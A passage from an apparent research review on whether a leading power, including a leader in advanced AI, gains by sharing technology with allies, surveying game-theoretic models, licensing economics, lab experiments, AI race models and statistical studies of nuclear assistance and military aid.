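If a second ally with a strength of 5 joined while the first was still at 2, the leader would have 10 of the coalition's 17, and both allies would have reason to fear it. Once the gift has raised the first ally to 6, the leader has 10 of 21, just under half, and the coalition is stable. Neither ally would rather join the threat, which would have 12 of 23 in a coalition with them and could expel them both. The gift thus reassures the allies by making the leader less dominant. The arrangement is fragile, however, because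 a leader that grew past 11 would again outweigh both allies together.

The model assumes harsher conditions than most alliances face. States seldom eliminate their former partners, and they rarely know each other's exact strength. Still, the model includes a disadvantage of a large lead that the first calculation left out. Allies may hold back from helping a leader that would not need them after victory.

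### Licensing a competitor

Firms face a milder form of the same problem when they license technology to a competitor. Economists have found several reasons why a dominant firm might do this.

One reason to share technology with a potential rival is to stop it from inventing something better. *Deterrence by market sharing* (Gallini, 1984) models an established firm facing a potential entrant that could research its own technology. The established firm first offers a licence. The entrant either accepts or pays for research with an uncertain outcome, and then the firms compete. The established firm may choose to let the entrant into its market, because an entrant with an adequate technology has less reason to look for a superior one.

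Suppose, with invented figures, that the established firm earns 100 as a monopolist. The entrant's research costs 20 and succeeds half the time. If it succeeds, the entrant earns 60 and the established firm earns 20. The entrant therefore expects 10 from research, after its cost, and the established firm expects 60. A licence with a royalty that gave the entrant 15 and the established firm 70 would be better for both, provided a court would enforce it. If the entrant could take the technology and stop paying, competition might leave each firm with 35, and the established firm would do better to refuse the licence.

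Part of the joint gain comes from avoiding spending on research. In *Licensing in the Theory of Innovation*, Gallini and Winter (1985) identify this as one of two gains from licensing; the other is replacing inefficient production methods. They also find that the possibility of licensing sometimes encourages research in an industry of two firms. Justen warns that offers to share AI could also encourage research.

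*Choosing the Competition and Patent Licensing* (Rockett 1990) models a leader that knows its advantage will end. A monopolist holds a patent, and a strong firm and a weak firm are waiting to enter the market. The monopolist can license one of them before the patent expires, after which anyone may enter. By licensing the weak firm, the monopolist can make the market too crowded for the strong firm to enter profitably, and so stay dominant after expiry. For example, if entry costs 15, a strong firm that would earn 20 against the monopolist alone might earn only 12 once a weak licensee is established, and so stay out. Rockett also presents real cases where the evidence suggests that licensors chose their competitors in this way.

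The result depends largely on the patent, which keeps the strong firm out until the weak one is established, and the strong firm cannot buy or destroy the weak one. A leader in a military technology has no such protection while it builds up its allies. Its aims also differ from the monopolist's, because a weak licensee helps a monopolist by taking up room in the market, while a leader facing an armed threat wants partners that add strength.

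*Licensees as Entry Barriers* (Eswaran 1994) models a situation closer to arming small states that would otherwise have stayed neutral. An established firm first licenses its technology to firms that would not have entered the market on their own. A potential entrant then decides whether entering is still worthwhile. The established firm may also subsidise its licensees' variable costs, the costs that rise with output, so that they produce more and leave less profit for the entrant. It may want the licensees even when they fail to keep the entrant out. The threat of extra output deters entry only if the potential entrant believes that the licences and subsidies will continue after it enters.

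These results do not remove the danger that the licensee becomes a rival. *A Dynamic Analysis of Licensing* (Choi, 1995) calls this the "boomerang" effect and studies it when contracts cannot cover everything that may happen later. Fear of future competition distorts the licence from the start. A grant-back clause, which obliges the licensee to share its improvements with the licensor, can reduce the distortion. Allies could agree to something similar, but no court can force a state to comply, and the leader may not learn of its ally's improvements.

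A licensing deal that benefits both firms can also leave society worse off by removing a competitor. *Entry-Deterrent Licensing Revisited* (Niu, 2024) models a newcomer that owns the better technology and licenses it to the established firm. The gain from licensing is higher if the newcomer stays out of the market.

### Whether a smaller lead makes AI developers careless

Sharing may affect the leader's behaviour as well as the ally's. If a developer of advanced AI has competitors close behind, it may skip precautions that slow it down. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the standard model of this problem. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of caution *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus caution builds the AI first, and its *s* is the probability that it avoids a disaster. A disaster is worth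 0 to everyone, and a team's own safe victory is worth 1 to it. If another team wins safely, a losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures its enmity towards the winner.

If two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ, the follower would have to set its caution just below *s* − Δ to win, where *s* is the leader's caution. Winning this way gives the follower a payoff of about *s* − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore stays back only if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, which limits how cautious the leader can be. Narrowing the lead makes the leader less careful in this model. With full enmity (*e* = 1), cutting the lead from 0.4 to 0.1 lowers the highest achievable chance of avoiding disaster from 40% to 10%.

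But it matters who catches up. An ally that would lose little from the leader's victory might have *e* = 0.1, and a lead of 0.1 over such an ally is enough for full caution. If the leader is 0.4 ahead of a fully hostile threat, it can keep *s* at 0.4 while it shares technology with the ally. If leakage cut its lead over the threat to 0.2, the leader would have to reduce *s* to 0.2. It would have to do the same if the ally came within 0.1 of the leader and the ally's enmity then rose to 0.5.

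The model leaves out luck, so a team that is far behind cannot win by taking risks. If luck is included, catching up can make a follower more careful. Suppose that a distant follower wins 5% of the time if it is careful and 25% if it is careless, that 40% of careless victories end in disaster, and that it values only its own safe victory. Carelessness gives it a 15% chance of a safe victory, three times its chance if it is careful. A follower that is nearly level might win 45% of the time if it is careful and 60% if it is careless. Carelessness then gives it only a 36% chance of a safe victory, so it prefers caution. These figures are invented, but they show that the effect of a smaller lead depends on how much a developer gains by cutting corners, which race models do not settle.

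Competitors in these models can only race, though real states could also attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state builds superintelligence. It concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war, because states about to fall behind cannot rely on the winner to show restraint. Fearon mentions that a rising state, here the AI leader, may gain by giving away some of its new strength if that removes the others' reason to attack. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains for much the same purpose. Applied to AI, the remedy points towards sharing with the states most likely to attack the leader. Those states also have the highest *e*, so a smaller lead over them forces the leader to be less careful.

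## Experiments with people and with AI agents

In theory, allies hold back when they expect to fight each other after victory, and a promise that nobody enforces has no effect. The economists Changxia Ke, Kai Konrad and Florian Morath tested both predictions on paid volunteers at the University of Munich. Their experiments use the same basic contest, in which two allies, A and B, compete against a lone player, C, for a prize. All three independently decide how many tokens to spend, and they don't get those tokens back even if they win. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of all tokens spent.

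In coalitional Blotto games, a gift can strengthen the giver, but this contest can't test for that effect because players can't give each other tokens. It does show how allies treat each other before and after they beat a common enemy, which matters to a leader deciding how far to trust a recipient.

### Allies who must fight over the prize

For a prize of 450 tokens and players who care only about money, the theory predicts that allies who will split the prize equally spend 50 tokens in total against C's 100, because each would rather let the other spend. They win a third of the time. If they have to fight each other for the whole prize after beating C, each expects to spend 112.5 tokens on that second fight, which halves what beating C is worth to them. They then spend only 18 tokens in total against C's 72 and win a fifth of the time.

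*Brothers in arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) found that allies did spend less against C when they expected to fight each other later. Once C was defeated, former allies fought each other harder than strangers did. Even allies who knew they would split the prize peacefully spent only about half as much combined as C did, according to *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window* (Max Planck Society, 2012).

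These effects may be fragile. A 2010 draft of *Brothers in arms*, with 240 subjects in four treatments, found neither of them. Allies who split the prize each spent about 16% of its value in the later rounds, so together they roughly matched C's 31%. The prospect of an internal fight made no significant difference. Average spending did not differ significantly between former allies fighting each other and strangers doing the same, although there were only 24 strangers, all in one session. In a questionnaire afterwards, 38% of the former allies said they had kept their spending low so that both would earn more, compared with 17% of the strangers. These answers helped to explain how much individuals spent.

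### Unequal shares and empty promises

The economists' next experiment supports the finding that allies hold back. Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*, let the winning allies choose between splitting the prize and fighting over it. If either chose to fight, a fight followed at least nine times out of ten. The 282 subjects each played 24 rounds, with new partners drawn at random every round, in one of four versions:

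- Base: the peaceful split was equal.
- Unequal: the peaceful split was 70% to 30%, and the computer decided at random, after the victory, who would get which share.
- Private: the split was equal, and before facing C each ally secretly declared whether it intended to split or fight.
- Public: the same, except that all the players saw the declarations.

We calculated the win rates below from the number of times alliances reached the stage after victory.

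| Version | Alliance beat C | Winning allies who chose to fight | Victories that ended in a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 48% | 13.6% | 24.0% |
| Unequal | 42% | 32.6% | 54.5% |
| Private | 49% | 16.8% | 27.5% |
| Public | 46% | 14.4% | 25.4% |

These figures come from a working paper, but the journal article, Ke, Konrad and Morath (2015), reports the same main findings.

Allies earned less on average by fighting than by splitting the prize. An equal split gave each ally 225 tokens. A fight gave each an even chance of winning all 450, but former allies spent an average of 165 on fighting, which left them with about 60 on average. Even the 30% share, worth 135, was more than twice that. Yet about a quarter of the victories with equal shares ended in a fight, as did more than half of those with unequal shares. The increase came from players offered the smaller share, who were about 20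 percentage points more likely to choose a fight than players offered an equal split.

The unequal split also weakened the alliance while it was still fighting C. Each ally spent about 17 fewer tokens on that fight than in the base version, where the average was about 54. A recipient that expects a poor share of the gains from a war may likewise contribute less to the fighting, even if the leader has equipped it well.

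The stakes were small, though. A player who rejected 135 tokens for a fight worth 60 gave up about €1.70 at the experiment's exchange rate, and only 6 of the 24 rounds counted for payment. Many people will give up that much to punish an unfair split, but a government facing another war might accept one.

Fights were about as common in the public and private versions as in the base version, even though allies said they intended to split 89% of the time in the public version and 81% in the private one. About 10% of winning allies in the public version fought after saying they would split, compared with about 6% in the private version. Some players may have used the public declaration to get more effort out of their partner. That would have made sense, because players whose partner openly declared an intention to fight spent about 31 fewer tokens against C.

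However, partners were anonymous and changed every round, so nobody could build the record of kept promises that Justen recommends. That removed one of the main reasons to keep a promise. The result therefore applies best to parties that don't expect to deal with each other again. Allied states usually expect to, unless the leader gets so far ahead that it no longer needs its allies.

The more a player had spent compared with its partner, the more likely it was to reject the peaceful split and fight, by roughly 5 percentage points for a gap of 50 tokens. Ke and colleagues suggest that such players may have felt entitled to the prize or wanted to punish a partner who had done too little. Sharing technology could create a similar grievance if the leader supplies the equipment and the recipient does most of the fighting. In the laboratory, each ally could see exactly what the other had spent.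 Real allies would also have to agree on how to compare different kinds of contribution, such as aircraft and soldiers' lives.

### Partners who choose each other

In both experiments the computer decided who was allied with whom, but a leader usually chooses who receives its technology, and they can refuse. *Endogenous group formation in experimental contests* (Herbst, Konrad and Morath, 2013) compared alliances that players chose with alliances that the computer imposed. Each of the 231 subjects played 15 rounds of each kind. In the rounds with a choice, players A and B each voted to ally or stand alone, and the computer settled disagreements at random. Winning allies had no chance to fight each other afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether chosen partners stay loyal after victory.

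In the last ten rounds, members of chosen alliances spent 62.9 tokens on average, compared with 51.9 in imposed ones. But chosen alliances won only slightly more often, 48.2% of their contests compared with 47.3%, because C also spent more against them. Herbst and colleagues put C's increase at about 13 tokens, though it was not significant in a second test that compared groups of players. Chosen alliances earned less than imposed ones, 40.4 tokens compared with 46.8.

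C could spend more, unlike the adversary in a coalitional Blotto game, and its extra spending cancelled out most of what the allies gained from choosing each other. If a leader builds a more committed coalition, the adversary may arm in response, leaving everyone to spend more for the same odds.

The players who had spent the most when competing alone were the least willing to join an alliance. They had good reason, because players who voted against an alliance but ended up in one spent 87.4 tokens on average, while their willing partners spent 49.6. When both had wanted the alliance, each spent 59.4. Reluctant players thus did most of the spending when paired with willing ones, much as Olson's exploitation hypothesis predicts for the larger members of real alliances.

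Sharing technology might not stop this kind of free-riding. It would give the weaker partner more resources, but the partners in this experiment already had equal resources and differed only in how much they were willing to spend.

### Learning agents that can give to each other

*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) trained small neural networks by trial and error to play a game in which players can give something away. These agents were far simpler than today's language models. They had no information about history or alliances and learned only from their scores.

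The researchers first generated 1,000 random games with three players and two possible actions each, and found that 54% contained what they call an alliance dilemma. In such a dilemma, two of the players would do better by working together against the third, but each is tempted to cheat or afraid of being cheated.

In one simple three-player game, a player loses if its action differs from that of the other two. If one player always picks the same action, the other two can beat it by both picking the opposite one, which earns them half the prize each. But a player that switches alone gets nothing. The learning agents ended up copying the fixed player, and each earned only a third of the prize.

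The game closest to technology sharing is Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips of its own colour. On its turn, a player must give one of these chips to another player or throw it away. After 15 turns, whoever has received the most chips wins, and tied winners share a payoff of 1. A player loses the chip either way, so the only downside of giving it is that it helps a competitor, which makes the chips more like know-how than like tanks.

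Hughes and colleagues repeated their training from ten random starting points and tried several arrangements:

- Three independent learners soon stopped giving altogether. They tied three ways and earned a third each.
- When a simple program that copied one learner's gifts replaced another of the learners, the first learner began to give. The two then tied for the win and earned half each.
- Two agents that could sign binding contracts to exchange chips consistently shared the win and shut out a third agent that could not.
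- When all three could sign binding contracts, they competed to be in the winning pair, and giving became common.

A further version replaced binding contracts with a penalty. An agent that signed a contract had six turns to keep it or lose 1 point, as much as the whole prize. This also led to alliances, though the agents gave less than under binding contracts, probably because some still broke their contracts. Early in training, the agents played at random, broke their contracts and risked learning never to sign. The researchers therefore had to make them propose contracts until they discovered that keeping one could benefit them.

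Giving died out among the independent learners because the recipient competed with the giver for the same prize, which never happens in a coalitional Blotto game. The known ending also made trust harder, because the last player to receive a chip has no reason to return the favour and the player before it can foresee this. A schedule of technology deliveries with a known end has the same weakness.

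No program enforces a contract between states. Revocable access works partly like the penalty in Gifting. But that penalty applied to both sides, whereas a leader that can revoke its allies' access can break the deal and still use the technology itself.

### Language models in strategy games

Language models can play strategy games in which players trade technology. In the *Civilization* games, each player runs a society that founds cities, researches technologies and fights wars. *DSGBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language-model agents make complex decisions, includes a version of *Civilization* in which agents can trade technologies, negotiate ceasefires and form alliances. *Digital Player* (2025) describes CivAgent, an agent that plays the similar game Unciv and can propose joint research agreements and bargain over money, cities, luxury goods and treaties.

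These games come much closer to the leader's decision than the Munich contests do, because a recipient can use what it gets against the giver and the players can negotiate at length. But if a player who trades technology scores well, that would not show that the trading caused the high score, because a strong player may have more to trade. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to replay the same starting position many times, allowing sharing in some runs and forbidding it in others, and record how often recipients later attacked the giver.

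Even then, the game's rules would determine much of the answer, because they fix what each technology does. A real leader has to guess how quickly a recipient could put know-how to use and whether the recipient could improve on it. CivAgent also gets help with forecasting, because its designers have the program estimate how events would change each civilisation's strength, and they include the estimate in the text the model reads before choosing.

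An agent's choices may also reflect what it has read about the game. *DSGBench* notes that players can learn strategy from the *Civilization* Wiki and online guides, and models trained on large amounts of web text have probably seen the same material. If an agent refuses to sell gunpowder to its neighbour, it may have reasoned about the danger or be repeating a common tip. Researchers could test which by renaming the technologies and changing what they do, so that the familiar advice is wrong.

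## Statistical studies of nuclear assistance and arms supplies

Political scientists can't run experiments on technology transfers between states, so they compare states that received a technology with states that did not. They have studied nuclear technology most closely, because few states can supply it and even secret transfers usually come to light within a few years. However, only nine states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, so every result rests on a handful of cases.

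### Who gives away the means to build a bomb

*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) defines sensitive nuclear assistance as help with the key materials and technologies of a nuclear arsenal. A state receives it when a more advanced state helps it design or build a weapon, gives it a significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, or helps it build a plant that could produce either. Such plants enrich uranium or reprocess used reactor fuel to extract plutonium. The definition covers mostly know-how and production capacity, and it excludes bombers, missiles, scientific exchanges and ordinary reactors.

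Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, asks why any state would make such a transfer. His data run from 1951 to 2000 and pair each possible supplier with each possible recipient in each year. The suppliers are nuclear-armed states and states that have mastered parts of the fuel cycle, and the recipients are all states without nuclear weapons, according to IGERT's *Understanding Why Nuclear States Provide Sensitive Nuclear Assistance*, a summary from the training programme that supported the research. He finds three patterns:

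- A supplier is less likely to help a state the more powerful it is relative to that state.
- It is more likely to help a state with which it shares an enemy.
- It is less likely to help anyone if a superpower can put pressure on it.

Money seems to have little effect on whether states provide nuclear assistance. Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008) adds that states that have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, provide less of it.

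Kroenig calls a supplier "powerful" if it can invade the recipient. Kroenig (2010), a talk also called *Exporting the Bomb*, explains why such a supplier has more to lose. Once the recipient has nuclear weapons, the supplier can no longer attack it or credibly threaten to. The supplier may also get drawn into the recipient's crises, and its offers of protection are worth less to a state that can protect itself. A supplier too weak to invade has none of these advantages to lose, and it may benefit if the new weapons constrain a stronger rival.

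The finding on shared enemies resembles the coalitional Blotto result, in which the giver gains because the enemy moves forces toward the recipient. In Kroenig's account, however, the giver gains because the enemy can no longer use its forces freely against the recipient. The finding on relative power is less encouraging for sharing technology, because a leader strong enough to defend its allies can often coerce them too, and it gives up that influence when it makes them independent.

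France's help to Israel illustrates this reasoning. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. Over the next seven years, France built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, gave it a weapon design, trained its scientists and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. By 1967 Israel had assembled its first weapon. France lost little by arming Israel, since the Suez crisis of 1956 had shown that it could no longer project much force in the region. Both countries also saw Nasser's Egypt as an enemy.

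The United States opposed the project. Kroenig thinks Washington had few ways left to stop it by the time American intelligence understood its extent. But American officials had noticed the collaboration by early 1958, and they later settled for occasional one-day visits to Dimona under tight Israeli control. France fits the claim about superpower pressure less well than the other two, because it was an American ally in NATO throughout.

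The alliance between France and Israel did not last. In June 1967 President de Gaulle imposed an arms embargo that stopped the delivery of fighter aircraft Israel had ordered, but Israel kept the nuclear reactor that France had helped it build at Dimona.

Kroenig's list contains only 14 pairs of supplier and recipient. France was the supplier in five of them, and China and Pakistan in three each. The data also include many thousands of pairs with no transfer, but they cannot be used to determine whether the pattern reflects a general rule or the foreign policies of three governments. NATO members made seven of the 14 transfers. This does not necessarily contradict the idea that superpowers restrain states that depend on them, since many of the states that could have supplied the technology were also superpower allies.

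The definition leaves out the wartime nuclear collaboration between Britain and the United States. It also excludes later American nuclear cooperation with Britain and France, because both already had the bomb. The data include Soviet help to China, although by Kroenig's reasoning Moscow was powerful enough to have refused.

### Competing for followers

If powerful states lose most when nuclear technology spreads, it is odd that the two most powerful began to share it in the 1950s. Colgan and Miller (2019), in *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing*, explain this by looking at each superpower as the head of a hierarchy, a group of states that follow its lead. They identify three ways in which one hierarchy can affect what happens inside the other:

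- Competitive shaming, where one leader's generosity makes the other look selfish.
- Outbidding, where each offers more than the other to keep or win followers.
- Cooperation between the two leaders, who in this case created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to place safeguards on nuclear assistance.

Much of what the superpowers shared was civilian technology, which falls outside Kroenig's definition, so both accounts can be right. A leader may withhold enrichment plants and still offer reactors to keep an ally from turning to the other side. Fuhrmann found a similar pattern in more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Suppliers favoured their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and democracies favoured other democracies.

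Refusing to transfer a technology protects a coalition leader only if the recipient cannot get it elsewhere. If a rival would supply the same reactor next year, the damage a defector could do with it is no longer a reason to refuse. But every supplier can reason this way, and together they may release more technology than any of them wanted to. Some research suggests that competition among nuclear suppliers leads them to lower their export standards.

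Competition among nuclear suppliers eased in the 1970s, and scholars disagree about why. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, after receiving help from many suppliers in the 1950s and 1960s. An essay from ISSF, a forum on security studies, describes the view that suppliers learned from the test how risky sharing was. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on export rules, and the United States began to threaten sanctions. The political scientist Eliza Gheorghe puts more weight on how strongly suppliers compete. If she is right, suppliers could abandon restraint when a new rivalry begins, but if they learned from India, they should stay cautious even then.

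### How much the help raises the chance of a bomb

Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* turns from the suppliers of nuclear assistance to the recipients. It gives four reasons why help should matter. The recipient gets designs that already work, and it learns from foreign engineers what would otherwise take years of trial and error. When China gave Pakistan enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully running. The recipient also saves money, and it may finish before other states can pressure it to stop. Iraq spent billions of dollars and tried several enrichment methods between 1981 and 1991 without building a weapon.

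Twelve countries received sensitive nuclear assistance between 1958 and 1997. A quarter of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had nuclear weapons by 2000, and North Korea tested one in 2006. Of the roughly 150 countries that never received such assistance, six, or about 4%, acquired weapons by 2000.

Recipients differed from other states in many ways, so Kroenig controlled for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, democracy and trade. He used a Cox model, which estimates how much a factor multiplies the risk that an event happens in a given year.

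| Comparison | Coefficient (standard error) | Yearly risk of acquiring weapons, relative to no assistance |
|---|---|---|
| No other factors considered | 3.323 (0.951) | About 28 times |
| With all controls | 2.093 (0.641) | About 8 times |
| With controls, only states with a weapons programme | 1.478 (0.694) | About 4.4 times |
| Recipients matched with similar non-recipients | 2.552 (1.029) | About 13 times |

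The multiplier in the last column is *e* raised to the power of the coefficient. Eight times the typical risk is still only around 1% a year, or between 15% and 20% over two decades, because acquisitions are rare. The models contain at most nine in 5,901 country-years, where a country-year is one country observed for one year.

The estimates are also imprecise, though the effect is probably real. The standard error in the model with all controls gives a 95% range of about 2 to 28 times. Among states that already had a weapons programme, which is the fairer comparison because all of them wanted the bomb, the range is about 1.1 to 17 times.

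The result depends on China, Israel and Pakistan. It remains statistically significant when Kroenig removes any one of them, but not when he removes any two. He calls this unsurprising, since that leaves only one recipient that acquired weapons. He is right about the count, but relying on so few cases means the statistics add little certainty to what a historian could learn from the three programmes.

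Another weakness is that the models record only whether a state received assistance, not how much. French help with reprocessing in Egypt counts the same as the reactor, plant and weapon design that France gave to Israel, even though Kroenig describes Egypt's programme as rudimentary. Other scholars doubt that technology alone is enough to build a bomb. Alexander Montgomery has argued that states without long experience of running a weapons programme still struggle after they receive help. Libya received enrichment technology and a weapon design from Pakistan but never built a bomb.

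Defence pacts may be an alternative to sharing. In the same models, states that had a pact with a nuclear-armed ally faced a yearly risk about 83% lower than other states, but this estimate barely meets the weakest usual standard of statistical significance and is not significant among states that already had a weapons programme. If the estimate is roughly right, promising allies protection reduces their desire for the technology, whereas sharing sensitive know-how makes them able to do without that protection.

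In Kroenig's cases, know-how also spread well beyond the first recipient. The Soviet Union helped China between 1958 and 1960. China gave Pakistan enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design between 1981 and 1986. From 1987 to 2002, Pakistan passed technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The Soviet Union had wanted to strengthen one ally against the United States, but it had no say over where the knowledge went next. The Defense Science Board's fear of re-transfer was therefore well founded, at least for this technology. Because later transfers can take decades, a model that includes only the first recipient understates the expected harm from leakage.

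### Whether civilian help has the same effect

The most contested claim, which Matthew Fuhrmann made in his 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, is that even peaceful assistance spreads nuclear weapons. He argued that civilian cooperation creates trained scientists and a bureaucracy with an interest in nuclear projects, which make a government more willing to start a weapons programme and more able to finish it. In later work, he found that the risk was greatest when the recipient also faced security threats. Even research reactors and the training of scientists, which suppliers had usually considered harmless, appeared to raise the risk.

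Kroenig ran a similar test and found the opposite relationship. Countries that had received foreign help to build a research or power reactor were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons in all of his models, and the difference was statistically significant in some. He suggests that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain, in which states give up pursuing nuclear weapons in return for civilian technology, may be working.

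Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) looked at power reactors alone. Between 1954 and 2000, countries with a working power reactor started a weapons programme in 0.17% of country-years, compared with 0.25% for other countries. When he included countries with reactors under construction, the order reversed, with 0.51% (four programmes in 780 country-years) against 0.20% (eleven in 5,418). With so few programmes, one more or one fewer would noticeably change the comparison.

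Miller then estimated nine models, combining three measures of an energy programme with three sets of controls. Energy programmes were associated with a lower chance of pursuing weapons in seven of the models, but the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero in any of the nine. He acknowledges that effects on rare events are hard to detect, but points out that most of his estimates were small and negative rather than large and uncertain.

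The order of events also counts against the idea that reactors lead states to start weapons programmes. Only five countries began an energy programme before they pursued weapons: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Of these, only Argentina already had a reactor running, and scholars dispute whether it ever meant to build a bomb. France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan started building power reactors after they had started their weapons programmes. Another 28 countries had energy programmes and never pursued weapons.

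Fuhrmann and Miller disagree partly because they count different things. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor. They include Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, all of which pursued weapons without an energy programme, according to Miller's list. Fuhrmann counts such countries as recipients of civilian help, while Miller counts them as countries without reactors. A count of agreements cannot show whether they contributed to these countries' weapons programmes or whether the countries signed because they were already interested in weapons.

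The type of civilian help also matters. Miller notes that Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found states were more likely to pursue or acquire weapons if they had received technical aid on the fuel cycle from the IAEA. Fuel-cycle skills are closely related to the enrichment and reprocessing covered by Kroenig's definition. An imported power station does much less to help a state build a bomb, particularly if the state cannot make its own fuel.

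Miller's explanation for his results is useful to a leader that wants to share technology without losing control. He argues that an energy programme makes a state more capable, but also exposes it to foreign inspectors and intelligence agencies and gives it something to lose. Sanctions would badly hurt a country that relies on imported fuel and parts for its electricity. Suppliers worked to create this dependence. A 1974 American government study argued that commercial cooperation could preserve influence through safeguards and reliance on external supply, and in 1978 the United States made its exports conditional on safeguards at all of a buyer's nuclear facilities. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same rule in 1992.

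The arrangement works like revocable access, but more slowly. Miller describes his evidence for these political restraints as preliminary. His null result fits the explanation, but it would also fit if reactors had little to do with weapons.

### Whether military aid buys cooperation

The nuclear studies measure whether recipients became more capable, but not whether they supported the supplier afterwards, which the strategy also requires. Research on conventional military aid comes closer to addressing that question.

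In *US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation* (2011), Patricia Sullivan, Brock Tessman and Xiaojun Li tested three possibilities about how American military aid affected recipients' cooperation after the Cold War. Aid might buy influence, as its defenders hope. It might make no difference, because states cooperate with a lone superpower whether or not they receive aid. Or the recipient might have the leverage, because the United States needs it too much to cut off its aid.

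With limited exceptions, higher aid was associated with less cooperation. The United States did not seem to reward cooperation either, since states that cooperated more tended to receive less aid later. These results count against the simplest version of the strategy, in which recipients cooperate because they are grateful for equipment and fear losing it.

Pakistan in the 1980s shows how a recipient can gain such leverage. The United States wanted to stop Pakistan from building a nuclear bomb, but it wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan more. It could have withdrawn its aid at any time, but that would have damaged the Afghan campaign, so it never gave the nuclear issue priority. Pakistan is thought to have assembled its first weapon by 1990. A leader's power to cut off supplies is worth little when it needs the recipient as much as the recipient needs the supplies.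 This also limits the case for sharing access instead of know-how, since the earlier comparison assumed that the leader would actually cut off access.

Aid may have worked even if cooperation is low, because the United States may send most aid to states that disagree with it, hoping to limit the disagreement. Everyday diplomacy also may not predict what a recipient would do in a war, since a government can vote against the leader at the United Nations for years and still fight beside it when a common enemy attacks.

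In *To Arm or to Ally?* (2016), Keren Yarhi-Milo, Alexander Lanoszka and Zack Cooper examine how a strong state decides whether to give a weaker one arms, a treaty or both. A treaty reassures the weaker state more than arms alone, but it carries a greater risk of dragging the stronger state into an unwanted war. The three scholars argue that the decision depends on how far the two states share security interests and on whether the weaker one could deter its main enemy by itself. They support this with the history of American relations with Taiwan and Israel.

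This argument complicates any comparison between states that received arms and states that received treaties. If a leading state signs treaties with partners that share its aims and only sells weapons to the others, its treaty partners will look more loyal. Researchers would then credit the treaties with agreement that existed before they were signed.

### How the choice of recipients distorts the results

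Selection bias affects every study in this field because leaders give technology to states they already trust or to states they are afraid of losing. Each habit distorts the comparison between recipients and other states in a different direction.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader has 50 trusted partners and 50 wavering ones and can supply technology to 50 of the 100. Trusted partners stay loyal 90% of the time with or without the technology. Wavering partners stay loyal 40% of the time without it and 50% with it.

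| Leader's choice | Loyalty of supplied states | Loyalty of the others | Apparent effect | True average effect on supplied states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 trusted, 10 wavering | 82% | 50% | +32 points | +2 points |
| 10 trusted, 40 wavering | 58% | 80% | −22 points | +8 points |

The leader that mostly supplies trusted partners gains almost no loyalty by doing so, although a simple comparison suggests that it gains a great deal. The leader that mostly supplies wavering partners gains four times as much loyalty from its technology, but the same comparison suggests that the technology drives allies away. The negative correlation in American military aid could arise because the aid goes mostly to wavering partners, although Sullivan and her colleagues tried to account for influence running in both directions.

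Estimates of how much allies reduce the leader's military burden face a similar problem. A leader may cut its military budget because the allies it has armed now provide part of the defense, or because the threat has faded. A growing threat would make it both arm its allies and raise its own spending. A researcher who measures the threat poorly could conclude that arming allies lowers the leader's spending in one decade and raises it in the next.

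Researchers can partly correct for reverse causation and for differences between recipients and other states. Miller measures the outcome a year after the reactors, which makes it less likely that a weapons programme caused the energy programme. Kroenig matches recipients with similar states that received no assistance. Before matching, recipients were in a lasting rivalry in 76% of observations, compared with 27% for other states, and 75% passed his threshold for industrial capacity, compared with 23%. Matching reduced both differences to about 2.5 percentage points.

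Matching controls only for measured characteristics. Two states can have the same income, rivals and trade while only one has a government determined to get the bomb, and that government will look harder for a supplier. Kroenig partly addresses this by comparing only states with weapons programmes, which reduces the estimated effect from eight times to about four. Loyalty is even harder to control for, because leaders often judge it from private conversations and intelligence that are not in any dataset.

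A better test would use a change in supply unrelated to any one recipient's behavior. The American export law of 1978 comes fairly close, since it changed the terms for all customers at once. Researchers could compare states that relied on American fuel with states that bought elsewhere, before and after the law, and see whose policies moved closer to Washington's. This comparison would still be flawed, because the states that relied on American fuel in 1978 had chosen to do so, and many were already close allies.

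## Wartime cases: radar, Lend-Lease and the atomic bomb

Three cases from the Second World War left unusually full government records: Britain's gift of radar to the United States, American Lend-Lease aid, and the joint work on the atomic bomb. Officials wrote down why they wanted to share and what they feared, so historians can sometimes tell from such records whether a recipient's loyalty came before or after the technology, which statistics rarely show. In each case they can follow the order of events, including what happened to the partnership after Germany's defeat. Three cases are too few to show how often sharing works, especially as Britain and the United States took part in all of them and were on the winning side.

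### Radar in return for factories

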